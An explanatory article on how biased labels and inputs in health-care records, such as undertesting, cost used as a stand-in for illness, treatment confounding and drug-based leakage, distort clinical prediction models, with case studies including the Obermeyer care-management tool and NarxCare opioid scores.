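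A developer can see when a test result is missing from a model's inputs, but a missing diagnosis is recorded in the label as a "no", which leaves no visible gap to fill in. Adding a count of each patient's tests can help when inputs are missing, but here it would help the model reproduce the false labels. Choosing a better outcome, which may help when a developer has used cost in place of illness, would not help either, because the label already refers to the right disease but leaves out many of the people who have it.

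Undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another only under some conditions. Chang and colleagues looked for these conditions using proofs and simulated patients whose true disease status they knew. When the two groups were alike in every recorded respect, the model could not treat them differently, so no gap in ranking accuracy appeared. When clinicians undertested the group with the higher risk of disease, the gap grew as the undertesting got worse. When clinicians undertested the lower-risk group instead, the groups' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01, because there were few cases to miss.

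Gaps also appeared when the signs of the disease differed between groups, as heart attack symptoms may differ between women and men. Clinicians who use one group's signs to decide whom to test will miss even high-risk patients in the other group.

The reassuring cases depend on strong assumptions, such as clinicians testing the highest-risk patients first. They also concern only how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank patients in an undertested group correctly and still underestimate every patient's risk, so a clinic that treats everyone above a fixed threshold could miss some who need treatment.

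Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a set of electronic health records from Boston. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures, chest X-rays and basic blood counts. The researchers note that this doesn't prove undertesting, because they did not compare patients at equal risk.

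*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) comes closer to proof, using administrative data. It compared the testing decisions of emergency doctors in Florida with a model's predictions of stroke risk. Strokes suit this comparison because researchers can often identify them afterwards, even if the first doctor missed them. Doctors were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. A model trained on labels from the first visit alone would reproduce this difference. Including later visits should recover some of the missed strokes, but only for patients who came back.

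A model trained on such labels can also keep the problem going. It predicts a low risk for an undertested group, doctors who follow its predictions order fewer tests for that group, and the next set of records contains even fewer of the group's cases.

### Estimating the diagnoses that nobody made

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried to measure and correct the error for chronic kidney disease. They used data on 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large research study, linked to their general practice records. Early kidney disease has no symptoms, and doctors find it mainly through a urine test. Other things being equal, the odds of having this test in a given six months were about ten times as high for people with diabetes as for people without it. Diabetes damages the kidneys, so doctors have good reason to check, but the extra testing also makes the link between the two diseases look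 stronger than it is.

Their method relies on how advanced the disease is when doctors find it. If a group's diagnoses come mostly at a late stage, doctors have probably missed many early cases in that group. The researchers treat each person's true condition (no disease, early disease or late disease) as a hidden state that can get worse every six months but never better. A test reveals the state. In people with no disease or early disease, the chance of a test depends on characteristics such as diabetes, age and sex. The researchers assume that late disease prompts testing at the same rate in everyone. The method uses the pattern of tests and diagnoses to estimate who probably had undetected disease. It then fills in the diagnoses doctors would have made if they had tested everybody as often as the most closely watched patients. The developer trains a new model on the completed data.

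By this estimate, doctors had diagnosed only 58% of the people with kidney disease by the end of five years, but 80% of those who also had diabetes. For every 100 cases an ordinary model predicted among people without diabetes, the completed data contained 155. Training on the completed data lowered the 155 to 101. The model's weight on diabetes fell from 0.68 to 0.39, so much of the apparent importance of diabetes seems to have come from testing.

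The same method supplied the missing diagnoses for both training and evaluation, so the results are weaker evidence for the correction than they appear. Simulated patients provide a fairer check because their true condition is known. In the simulations, the method removed nearly all of the error when its assumptions held. When the simulated medical tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the undertested group still had 120 cases for every 100 predicted, compared with 133 with an ordinary model.

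A version of the kidney model without sex, ethnicity and deprivation made the same error as the ordinary one. Women had lower odds of a test than men, but people who were not white and people in the most deprived areas unexpectedly had higher odds than others. The researchers suspect that doctors tested these two groups more because they had other illnesses that were missing from the analysis.

Few datasets record both whether people were diagnosed with a disease and whether they actually had it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses one that does, covering diabetes in people with and without health insurance. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of having diabetes. A model that accounted for uninsured people's greater difficulty getting diagnosed was well calibrated against the true cases, although it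 was not trained on them. Its developers had to know in advance that lack of insurance was the obstacle to diagnosis.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes a method that estimates the labels of untested patients, retrains the model on them and repeats. In experiments, it worked best when clinicians undertested the group with more disease but still tested a fair number of patients overall. When tests were very scarce, it did worse than simpler methods. Such corrections need some tested patients in every group, and an insurance file may contain hardly any among people who seldom see a doctor.

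### Choosing patients with enough data

Researchers often exclude records that contain little data. They may require a visit in the past year, or at least two results from a certain blood test. In one study cited by Rusanov and colleagues, only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had enough data. These requirements favour sick people, even though they seem like neutral checks on data quality.

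Rusanov and colleagues measured how strongly illness is associated with the amount of data in a patient's record. They needed a measure of health that did not depend on how full the record was, so they used the rating that an anaesthetist gives each patient before a procedure. This rating draws on an examination and on conversations with family and other doctors, as well as the record. For 10,000 patients from three affiliated New York hospitals, they counted the days in the previous year on which the electronic health record showed a laboratory result or a medication order. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, type of procedure and whether the patient was already in hospital, severely ill patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

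The rule also includes some healthy people. About 18% of the sample were living organ donors or women with uncomplicated pregnancies. Nearly all were in good health, but they averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because donors and pregnant women have routine tests. A model that treated frequent testing as a sign of illness would overestimate their risk.

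All the patients had received an anaesthetic, and many had probably been referred from elsewhere, so the ratios may differ in ordinary general practice. Rusanov and colleagues also caution that they did not examine billing data. The same bias seems likely there, since each visit or test an insurer pays for adds a claim, but its size could differ.

Training a model on people with full records is risky if hospitals will later use it to score everyone. In the New York sample, a quarter of patients had no laboratory results in the previous year, and more than half had no medication orders. If the developer chooses the test set by the same rule as the training set, both will exclude these patients, and nobody will find out how well the model works for them until a hospital starts to use it.

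## What goes wrong when cost stands in for illness?

Insurance claims record what each patient's care cost, so cost is an easy label to collect. Developers who want to predict how ill people will be next year have often trained models to predict their costs instead. But cost measures the care people receive, not the care they need, so it can misrepresent illness even when every bill is correct and complete.

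### A tool for choosing patients

The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so places are scarce. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the tool at a large academic hospital. The paper cites industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

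The tool's inputs came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

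Outsiders can rarely examine how a commercial model works. Here the researchers had the model's inputs, label and scores, as well as data on the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, so they could find the cause of the error.

### Comparing patients with the same score

The hospital treated the score as a measure of need. If it measures need equally well in both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

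E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the score, H is a measure of health in the year the score is meant to predict, and E is the average. The researchers took H from electronic health records, using the number of active chronic conditions as well as blood pressure and laboratory results.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher systolic blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg) and worse blood sugar control than white patients with the same score. These measurements are useful evidence because they don't depend on how many diagnoses a doctor recorded, although only patients who were tested have results.

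Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a tool without this gap. They swapped white patients just above a threshold for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is often quoted, but it isn't a forecast of whom a better model would choose, because the simulation never brings in sick white patients from below the threshold and uses each patient's actual number of conditions, which no model could predict perfectly.

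Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). They also made up 17.7% of the automatically identified group, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample. A hospital that checked only the average scores and these percentages would have missed the problem, and might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

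Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Filling the same places at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on other things, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' decisions.

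### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The tool predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the tool passed the usual test of calibration across the two groups. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

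A model can pass this test and still misallocate care. Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in group A but only $1,500 in group B.

| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

A perfect model of cost would predict every figure in the table exactly. If a programme admitted everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, people in group A would qualify with three conditions, but people in group B would need four. A more accurate model could not remove this difference, because this one already makes no errors. In the lecture slides *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan writes this as an equation in which accurate prediction of utilisation equals biased prediction of health.

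In the hospital's data, Black patients' annual costs were $1,801 lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Overall, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients, but their average cost was only 12% higher. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

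Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations from earlier research. Poverty can limit people's use of care, and Black patients in the United States are more often poor. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or through lower trust in doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test how much each explanation contributes to the gap in their own study.

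Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the error, because other inputs also indicated who would cost less. In the invented example, a group B patient with three conditions cost only $4,500 last year, so a model given last year's costs can predict $4,500 again without using her group. If the real tool's inputs had not reflected the gap in costs, it would have given equally ill patients the same score and overestimated what Black patients would cost. The close match between the two groups' costs at each score suggests that the inputs reflected much of the gap. Adding race would not have solved the problem either, since the model would still have been predicting cost.

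### Trying other labels

There is a reasonable case for using cost as the label. Care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients may have the most to gain. Cost is also the right label for setting a budget. But the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that the programmes mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home.

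The researchers therefore trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted what the researchers call avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active in the coming year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, examining the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

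| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The top group then accounted for somewhat less of the total cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which the programmes are best placed to reduce. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have found them similar and might have picked any of them.

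None of these labels measures illness directly. Avoidable cost depends on where people go for help. Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year and white patients 0.19, but some of that difference could come from people who couldn't get an appointment with their own doctor. The label would overstate illness in those patients and understate it in people who avoid hospitals altogether.

A count of chronic conditions gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Like any label built from diagnoses, it also leaves out undiagnosed conditions. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year versus 4.94) even though they were sicker, so their doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the true gap in illness at the 97th percentile was wider than 26.3%, and the model trained on chronic conditions would still have ranked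 some Black patients too low.

Even a perfect measure of illness would only be a proxy for who would benefit from joining the programme. Some very sick patients may already have all the help that a nurse could arrange, while a less sick patient might avoid a crisis with one extra appointment. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, which a model that only predicts illness or cost can't do.

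The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

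This is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem, since little else had changed, but it is weaker evidence that the new scores were fair. Success was again measured by counting recorded conditions, so the test also left out any conditions that doctors had missed in Black patients. The 84% also comes from an experiment on existing data, and the paper describes a wider rollout only as a goal.

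Sometimes a developer can ask patients about their symptoms. Mullainathan gives an example from knee arthritis, using X-rays instead of administrative data. Doctors usually grade the disease from an X-ray, but the grade explains only about 10% of the variation in patients' pain. Pain scores differed by 10.6 points between racial groups, and adjusting for the grade reduced the gap only to 9.7. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades would overlook whatever the doctors do. When researchers instead trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays, it found signs that explained more of the gap. Reported pain is also distorted by factors such as access to pain medication, and a claims file would not contain pain scores.

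### A marker that overstates illness

Cost made Black patients look healthier than they were, but records of care can also make patients look sicker than they are. The return of a cancer after surgery is hard to find in routine data without reading each patient's notes, so researchers often infer it from later diagnosis codes and treatments. *Using Biased Proxy As Outcomes for Prediction Models* (Khor, Basu and colleagues, 2022) checked such a marker for colorectal cancer against a detailed review of the charts of 175 patients who had had surgery in a large US health system.

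| | Marked recurrences that were real | Five-year recurrence by the marker | Five-year recurrence by chart review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| Black patients | 82% | 55% | 43% |
| Hispanic patients | 73% | 57% | 41% |

Overall, about 85% of the recurrences the marker identified were real, and 95% of the patients it cleared had no recurrence. However, it overestimated recurrence among Black and Hispanic patients but not among white patients. The chart review suggested that this was partly because the marker could misclassify a late first round of treatment as treatment for a recurrence. Delays in care made these patients look sicker, although in a model of cost the same delays might make a patient look less expensive to treat.

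Only about 19 of the patients were Black and about 44 were Hispanic, so a few errors could change the percentages considerably. Still, the study gives a reason not to apply a standard correction to every label based on the use of care. A developer who assumed that such labels always understate illness in disadvantaged groups, and adjusted those groups' risks upwards, would have made this label worse.

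Members of the same team later trained models on a label of this type. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used linked cancer registry data and electronic health records for 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which insures and treats its members. The models were meant to help doctors decide how closely to watch each patient after surgery.

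A model that excluded race and ethnicity had an AUROC of 0.75. When the researchers counted a predicted risk of 5% or more as high, the model missed 12.0% of recorded recurrences in Hispanic patients and 3.1% in white patients. Adding race and ethnicity narrowed the gap, to 9.2% in Hispanic patients and 7.9% in white patients, and improved calibration for Black patients. The researchers conclude that omitting race can make a model less fair, which is relevant to the debate over removing race from clinical tools.

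The label makes that conclusion less secure. Within three years, the records showed a recurrence in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 9.5% of white patients. If delayed treatment accounts for some of the difference, a model that uses race may partly be learning where the label is wrong. Testing it against the same label would then count those errors as better predictions. Khor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the label could affect their results by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction. Chart review of a larger sample would help to settle the question.

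### Cost and utilisation labels today

Cost was the industry's usual measure when Obermeyer and colleagues wrote their study. They cite a 2016 Society of Actuaries report that compared ten of the most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since the study.

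At least one major product, the Johns Hopkins Adjusted Clinical Group (ACG) System, still comes with models that predict costs, hospital stays and readmissions. The software is long established and widely used, and it sorts patients by their diagnoses, drugs and use of care. In *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods could improve such predictions. They belong to the group that develops the system, and royalties from it pay part of their salaries.

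Researchers used 2019 insurance claims for 350,463 members of Johns Hopkins health plans to predict who would be admitted to hospital in 2020 and who would be among the most expensive 5%. They recognise that both outcomes measure the use of care, but also describe them as informative general indicators of clinical risk, the same assumption that failed in the care-management tool.

The strongest predictors of high cost, which included pregnancy, HIV and very high costs in the previous year, show how far cost can diverge from poor health. A healthy woman who is about to give birth will have an expensive year, and so will a man whose HIV is well controlled by costly drugs. Costs from 2020 can also mislead because, as Kitchen and colleagues note, people used less care in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. A patient who put off treatment that spring would have cost less without being any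 healthier.

XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted high cost only slightly better than standard logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.891 compared with 0.886. In the care-management study, changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The two studies measured different things, but a health system worried about who gets help would probably gain more from reconsidering its label than from buying a more sophisticated model.

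Kitchen and colleagues do not report how many customers use the ACG System's cost predictions to choose patients for extra care, and they call for further work on fairness before anyone uses their new models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 US states used AI for some operational purposes, but that figure covers many kinds of tool, including those that process claims, so it doesn't show how common cost labels are. The brief adds that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

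An insurer might also lack the data to repeat the comparison of Black and white patients. In the Johns Hopkins claims, 47.6% of patients had no race or ethnicity on record. Claims also don't include the blood pressure readings and laboratory results that showed how much sicker Black patients were than white patients at the same score.

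## When do prescriptions and treatments mislead a model?

Doctors choose treatments for reasons linked to a patient's risk, so a recorded treatment both indicates that risk and changes it. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion *confounding by indication*. For example, doctors prescribe insulin to people with high blood sugar, so the two appear together in the records even though insulin lowers blood sugar. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a model that generates sequences of clinical events. In a test of whether drugs in these sequences had the effects that pharmacology predicts, insulin was associated with higher blood sugar. The paper attributes this to confounding by indication and concludes that the model learned associations without distinguishing them from causes.

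A model can still make sound predictions from such an association. The danger arises when those predictions are used to decide who gets treatment, as nearly happened in a 1990s pneumonia project.

### Good treatment can hide the risk

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues published results from a project that compared methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. The data came from hospital patients and were much richer than a claims file because they included examinations, blood tests and chest X-rays.

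*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was really in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average.

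Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma die at a rate of 20% without intensive care and 5% with it, and that 90% of them receive it. Their recorded mortality is

(90% × 5%) + (10% × 20%) = 6.5%

Suppose 6.5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients. Asthma then looks protective. If a hospital uses a model trained on these records to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all the asthma patients go home and all the others stay. If the asthma patients do as badly at home as those who missed intensive care, 20% of them will die.

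Like the hypothetical model that relied on home visits, this model would pass a test on past records, because 6.5% of the asthma patients did die. It would also pass at any other hospital that treats asthma patients the same way.

The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change its weight for asthma by hand.

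Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It matched or beat the other methods they tried, with an AUROC of 0.857, but again treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. They propose that experts remove or redraw such terms in the model.

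*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises this kind of patch. The training data show how likely patients are to survive with usual hospital care, but the decision depends on how likely they are to survive at home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but this was false for asthma patients.

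The invented figures support this criticism. Setting the weight on asthma to zero would raise asthma patients' predicted risk to roughly 10%, the same as other patients', but that is only half the risk they would face at home. The 10% also assumes hospital care, so even after correcting the asthma term, the hospital couldn't use the model to identify which of the other patients it can safely send home.

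Adding the treatment as an input may not solve the problem either. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes the hospital's treatment policy as the confounder, but warns that variables that come after treatment or change its effect must be handled differently from ordinary inputs. When a patient arrives with pneumonia, doctors have not yet decided on intensive care. Methods that predict a patient's risk if untreated address the right question, but they depend on data from comparable untreated patients. In the example, only 100 of the 1,000 asthma patients went without intensive care, and doctors may have chosen this because theirs were the mildest cases.

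### A drug can restate the diagnosis

A prescription can also reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) used electronic health records from the US state of Maine to predict who would be first diagnosed with high blood pressure. They built their model on 2013 records from 823,627 people and tested it on 2014 records from 680,810 people, where it had an AUROC of 0.870. About half of the people in the highest risk category were diagnosed within a year.

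Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, note that five of the model's six most important inputs, listed in an appendix, were common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril and amlodipine. They argue that the model may have identified people who already had high blood pressure but didn't yet have the diagnosis on record. A doctor can infer this from the prescription alone. The journal invited the original study's corresponding author to reply but received no response.

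Such a drug can inflate a score. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people with no recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure take a blood-pressure drug.

| | Diagnosis recorded next year | No diagnosis recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a blood-pressure drug | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Doesn't take one | 45 | 855 | 900 |

A model whose only input is whether a person takes the drug has an AUROC of 0.76. Among the 900 people who don't take it, the group in which a prediction might provide new information, the AUROC is 0.5.

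Doctors also prescribe some of these drugs for heart failure, angina or kidney disease, so the drugs are an imperfect sign of the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues had no access to the data and could not say how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs, so they asked for a new figure calculated without the drugs.

Comparison with other models gives a rough idea of how much the drugs add to accuracy. *Predicting new cases of hypertension in Swedish primary care* used diagnosis codes but no drugs and had an AUROC of about 0.75. The Swedish researchers matched people with and without the diagnosis by age and sex, so neither could improve the model's accuracy. They also excluded people with diabetes or cardiovascular disease. The gap between 0.75 and 0.87 therefore can't be attributed to the drugs alone.

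*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* used dispensed blood-pressure drugs as the label instead of as inputs. Like a diagnosis code, this label partly reflects who sees doctors. The best model had an AUROC of 0.771, and its leading predictors were age, body mass index and administrative indicators of health care use.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues measured the effect of leakage in data on Covid-19 patients in Mexico. A model that predicted admission to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.76 when its inputs included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient enters intensive care. Without ventilation as an input, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and positive predictive value fell from 49% to 17%. Antibiotic orders can cause similar leakage in sepsis prediction.

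In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed reports of leakage and found that it affected 294 papers in 17 fields. They use the hypertension model as an example of a model with an illegitimate input, meaning one that stands in for the outcome. Ye's team had tested the model on a later year, which is good practice, but that year would also include people whose hypertension was treated but not recorded. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can detect leakage, so a developer has to work out the order of events.

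### A drug can treat a disease that nobody has diagnosed yet

Some diseases cause symptoms for months or years before a doctor diagnoses them. Doctors treat the symptoms in the meantime, so the treatment appears to precede the disease. Epidemiologists call this *protopathic bias*. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* gives the example of painkiller use, which is strongly associated with advanced prostate cancer. The cancer often spreads to the bones and causes pain before anyone diagnoses it, so the cancer leads to the painkiller use rather than the reverse.

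The same bias probably affects a prediction model in *Machine learning prediction of incidence of Alzheimer's disease* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2020). The study used South Korean health insurance data, including check-up results, on 40,736 people over 65. One of the strongest predictors in its logistic regression was the antipsychotic zotepine, which raised the predicted odds of Alzheimer's disease by 35%.

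Park and colleagues offer two explanations for the association between zotepine and dementia. Doctors may have prescribed the drug for agitation or other early symptoms of dementia before they diagnosed it. Or people with schizophrenia, which zotepine usually treats, may be more likely to develop dementia. They doubt the second explanation because the model did not select the diagnosis code for schizophrenia as an important predictor. They suggest that the association reflects common practice in dementia care and warn against interpreting it as causal.

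They were less cautious about tolfenamic acid, a painkiller associated with a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. Citing laboratory research, they suggest it as a potential drug against dementia. But prescribing could explain this association too. Someone in the early stages of dementia may complain less about pain, or a doctor may avoid giving painkillers to a frail patient.

The ranking of predictors came from a version of the model that used data up to the year of diagnosis, when early symptoms and their treatment would be most common. The best model with these data had an AUROC of 0.898. The AUROC fell to 0.775 when the data stopped a year earlier, and to 0.677 with a gap of three years. Some of this fall would occur even without protopathic bias, because the distant future is harder to predict. The amount of data also varied with the gap, which Park and colleagues suspect is why the AUROC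 rose to 0.725 at four years.

Treatment for early symptoms can bias a model of a slow disease even when its input data end years before diagnosis. Nori, Hane and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying incident dementia by applying machine learning*, used US insurance claims from the fourth and fifth years before a dementia diagnosis. Their model had an AUROC of 0.693 on a test set that also included many younger people. Its strongest predictor was a code for memory loss, so some patients evidently had symptoms at least three years before their recorded diagnosis. Several antidepressants and two drugs for an overactive bladder also raised the predicted risk. The claims don't show whether these drugs were treating early dementia, whether depression increased the risk of dementia, or whether the drugs themselves contributed.

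A treatment for early symptoms is a useful clue if the aim is to find a disease sooner, but how useful depends on how much sooner. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, used the electronic health records of US veterans, including 19,426 with pancreatic cancer. They worried that codes entered shortly before diagnosis might record signs that any clinician would recognise, so they trained one version of their model without the last three months of data. Accuracy fell, as they expected. Adding drugs to diagnoses still raised the AUROC for cancer within three years from 0.789 to 0.822. But only 37% of the cancers among the highest-risk patients came more than 100 days after the prediction.

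The diabetes drug metformin was among the most predictive inputs for high-risk patients in Zheng and colleagues' model. They cite research linking metformin to a lower risk of pancreatic cancer, and interpret its role in the model as a marker of underlying illness.

Drug records do not always change a model's predictions much. *A comparison of prediction approaches for identifying prodromal Parkinson disease* used Medicare claims and found that adding prescriptions to diagnoses and procedures left patients in almost the same order of risk (a rank correlation of 0.995). The diagnoses and procedures probably contained most of the same information. If so, a model without drug records would still have the early symptoms among its inputs.

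Claims data may also give the wrong date of diagnosis, so signs of an already diagnosed disease can be mistaken for early symptoms. *Machine learning-based algorithms applied to drug prescriptions and other healthcare services* used Sicilian claims to look for acromegaly, a rare hormonal disease. The researchers acknowledge that the date they used might not match the first diagnosis, so some of their predictors may be treatments for acromegaly itself.

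### Prescriptions reflect habits and places

In drug trials, people who take even a placebo as prescribed have lower mortality than people who don't. The placebo can't have protected them, so the two groups must differ in other ways. People who take their tablets may also exercise, eat well and keep their appointments, while people who stop may do so because they are getting sicker. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy-adherer effect*.

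A model trained on dispensing records can learn that regular refills of almost any preventive drug predict a long life. This association doesn't show that the drug works or that reminding people to collect it would save lives.

Screening can have a similar association with health. In the dementia model of Nori and colleagues, a screening mammogram was the only medical code that lowered the predicted risk, reducing the odds by about 22%. The researchers suggest that doctors consider life expectancy and quality of life when they offer screening, so a mammogram, which does not itself protect the brain, may be a sign that a woman is healthier.

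A patient's prescriptions also depend on where she lives and who treats her. In the United States, doctors and pharmacists see scores based partly on such differences when they decide whether to supply opioids.

### Opioid risk scores

US states run prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are databases of the opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. Many of them include NarxCare, Bamboo Health's software for turning a patient's record into scores. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* that 44 of the 54 programmes used it, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* gives 52.

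Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes two kinds of score, both running from 0 to 999. Narx Scores summarise a patient's exposure to opioids, sedatives and stimulants. The Overdose Risk Score is supposed to indicate a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose. Its nine inputs are measures of opioid and sedative doses and counts of prescribers and pharmacies over various periods. The total opioid dose in the past year has the largest weight, at about 25% to 30%.

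All nine inputs come from the monitoring database. DC Health's earlier *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) said the predictive scores might also use medical claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data.

The number of prescribers a patient sees can reflect how a clinic is staffed. Bamboo Health's own document describes a 36-year-old man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year. His opioid Narx Score of 671 puts him in roughly the top 1% of patients. According to the document, such a patient may attend a clinic with many doctors, or may depend on urgent care and emergency departments because he can't get other care. The formula gives him the same score in either case. Narx Scores also rank patients against others in the same state's database, so the same prescriptions could produce different scores in two states.

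Bamboo Health trained the Overdose Risk Score on over 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses, and 500,000 others of similar age and sex who had also taken controlled drugs. It later tested the score on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients in a second state. In the table, *specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom the score did not flag. The last row is calculated from the company's published counts.

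| | Training state, 2013–2016 | Second state, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 57% | 63% |
| Specificity | 81% | 41% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 52% |
| Deaths among people with scores below 200 | 21% of all deaths | 53% of all deaths |

In the second state, the score flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who didn't, so a flag barely distinguished the two groups. More than half of the people who died had scores in the lowest band. The odds of death were still 4.4 times as high for people scoring 500 or more as for those scoring below 200, compared with at least 12 times as high in the training state.

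The positive predictive values are also much higher than they would be in ordinary use. A value of 75% fits a sample in which half the people died. With one death for every 100 other patients, as in the training data, the same sensitivity and specificity give a value of about 3%. In the second state's data, the equivalent figure is about 1%.

Bamboo Health gives two reasons for the change between the periods. Illegal opioids, which no monitoring database records, became a much larger cause of overdose deaths. More patients also received medication for opioid addiction, such as buprenorphine, and among people who died, the share who had received it rose from 7% to 23%.

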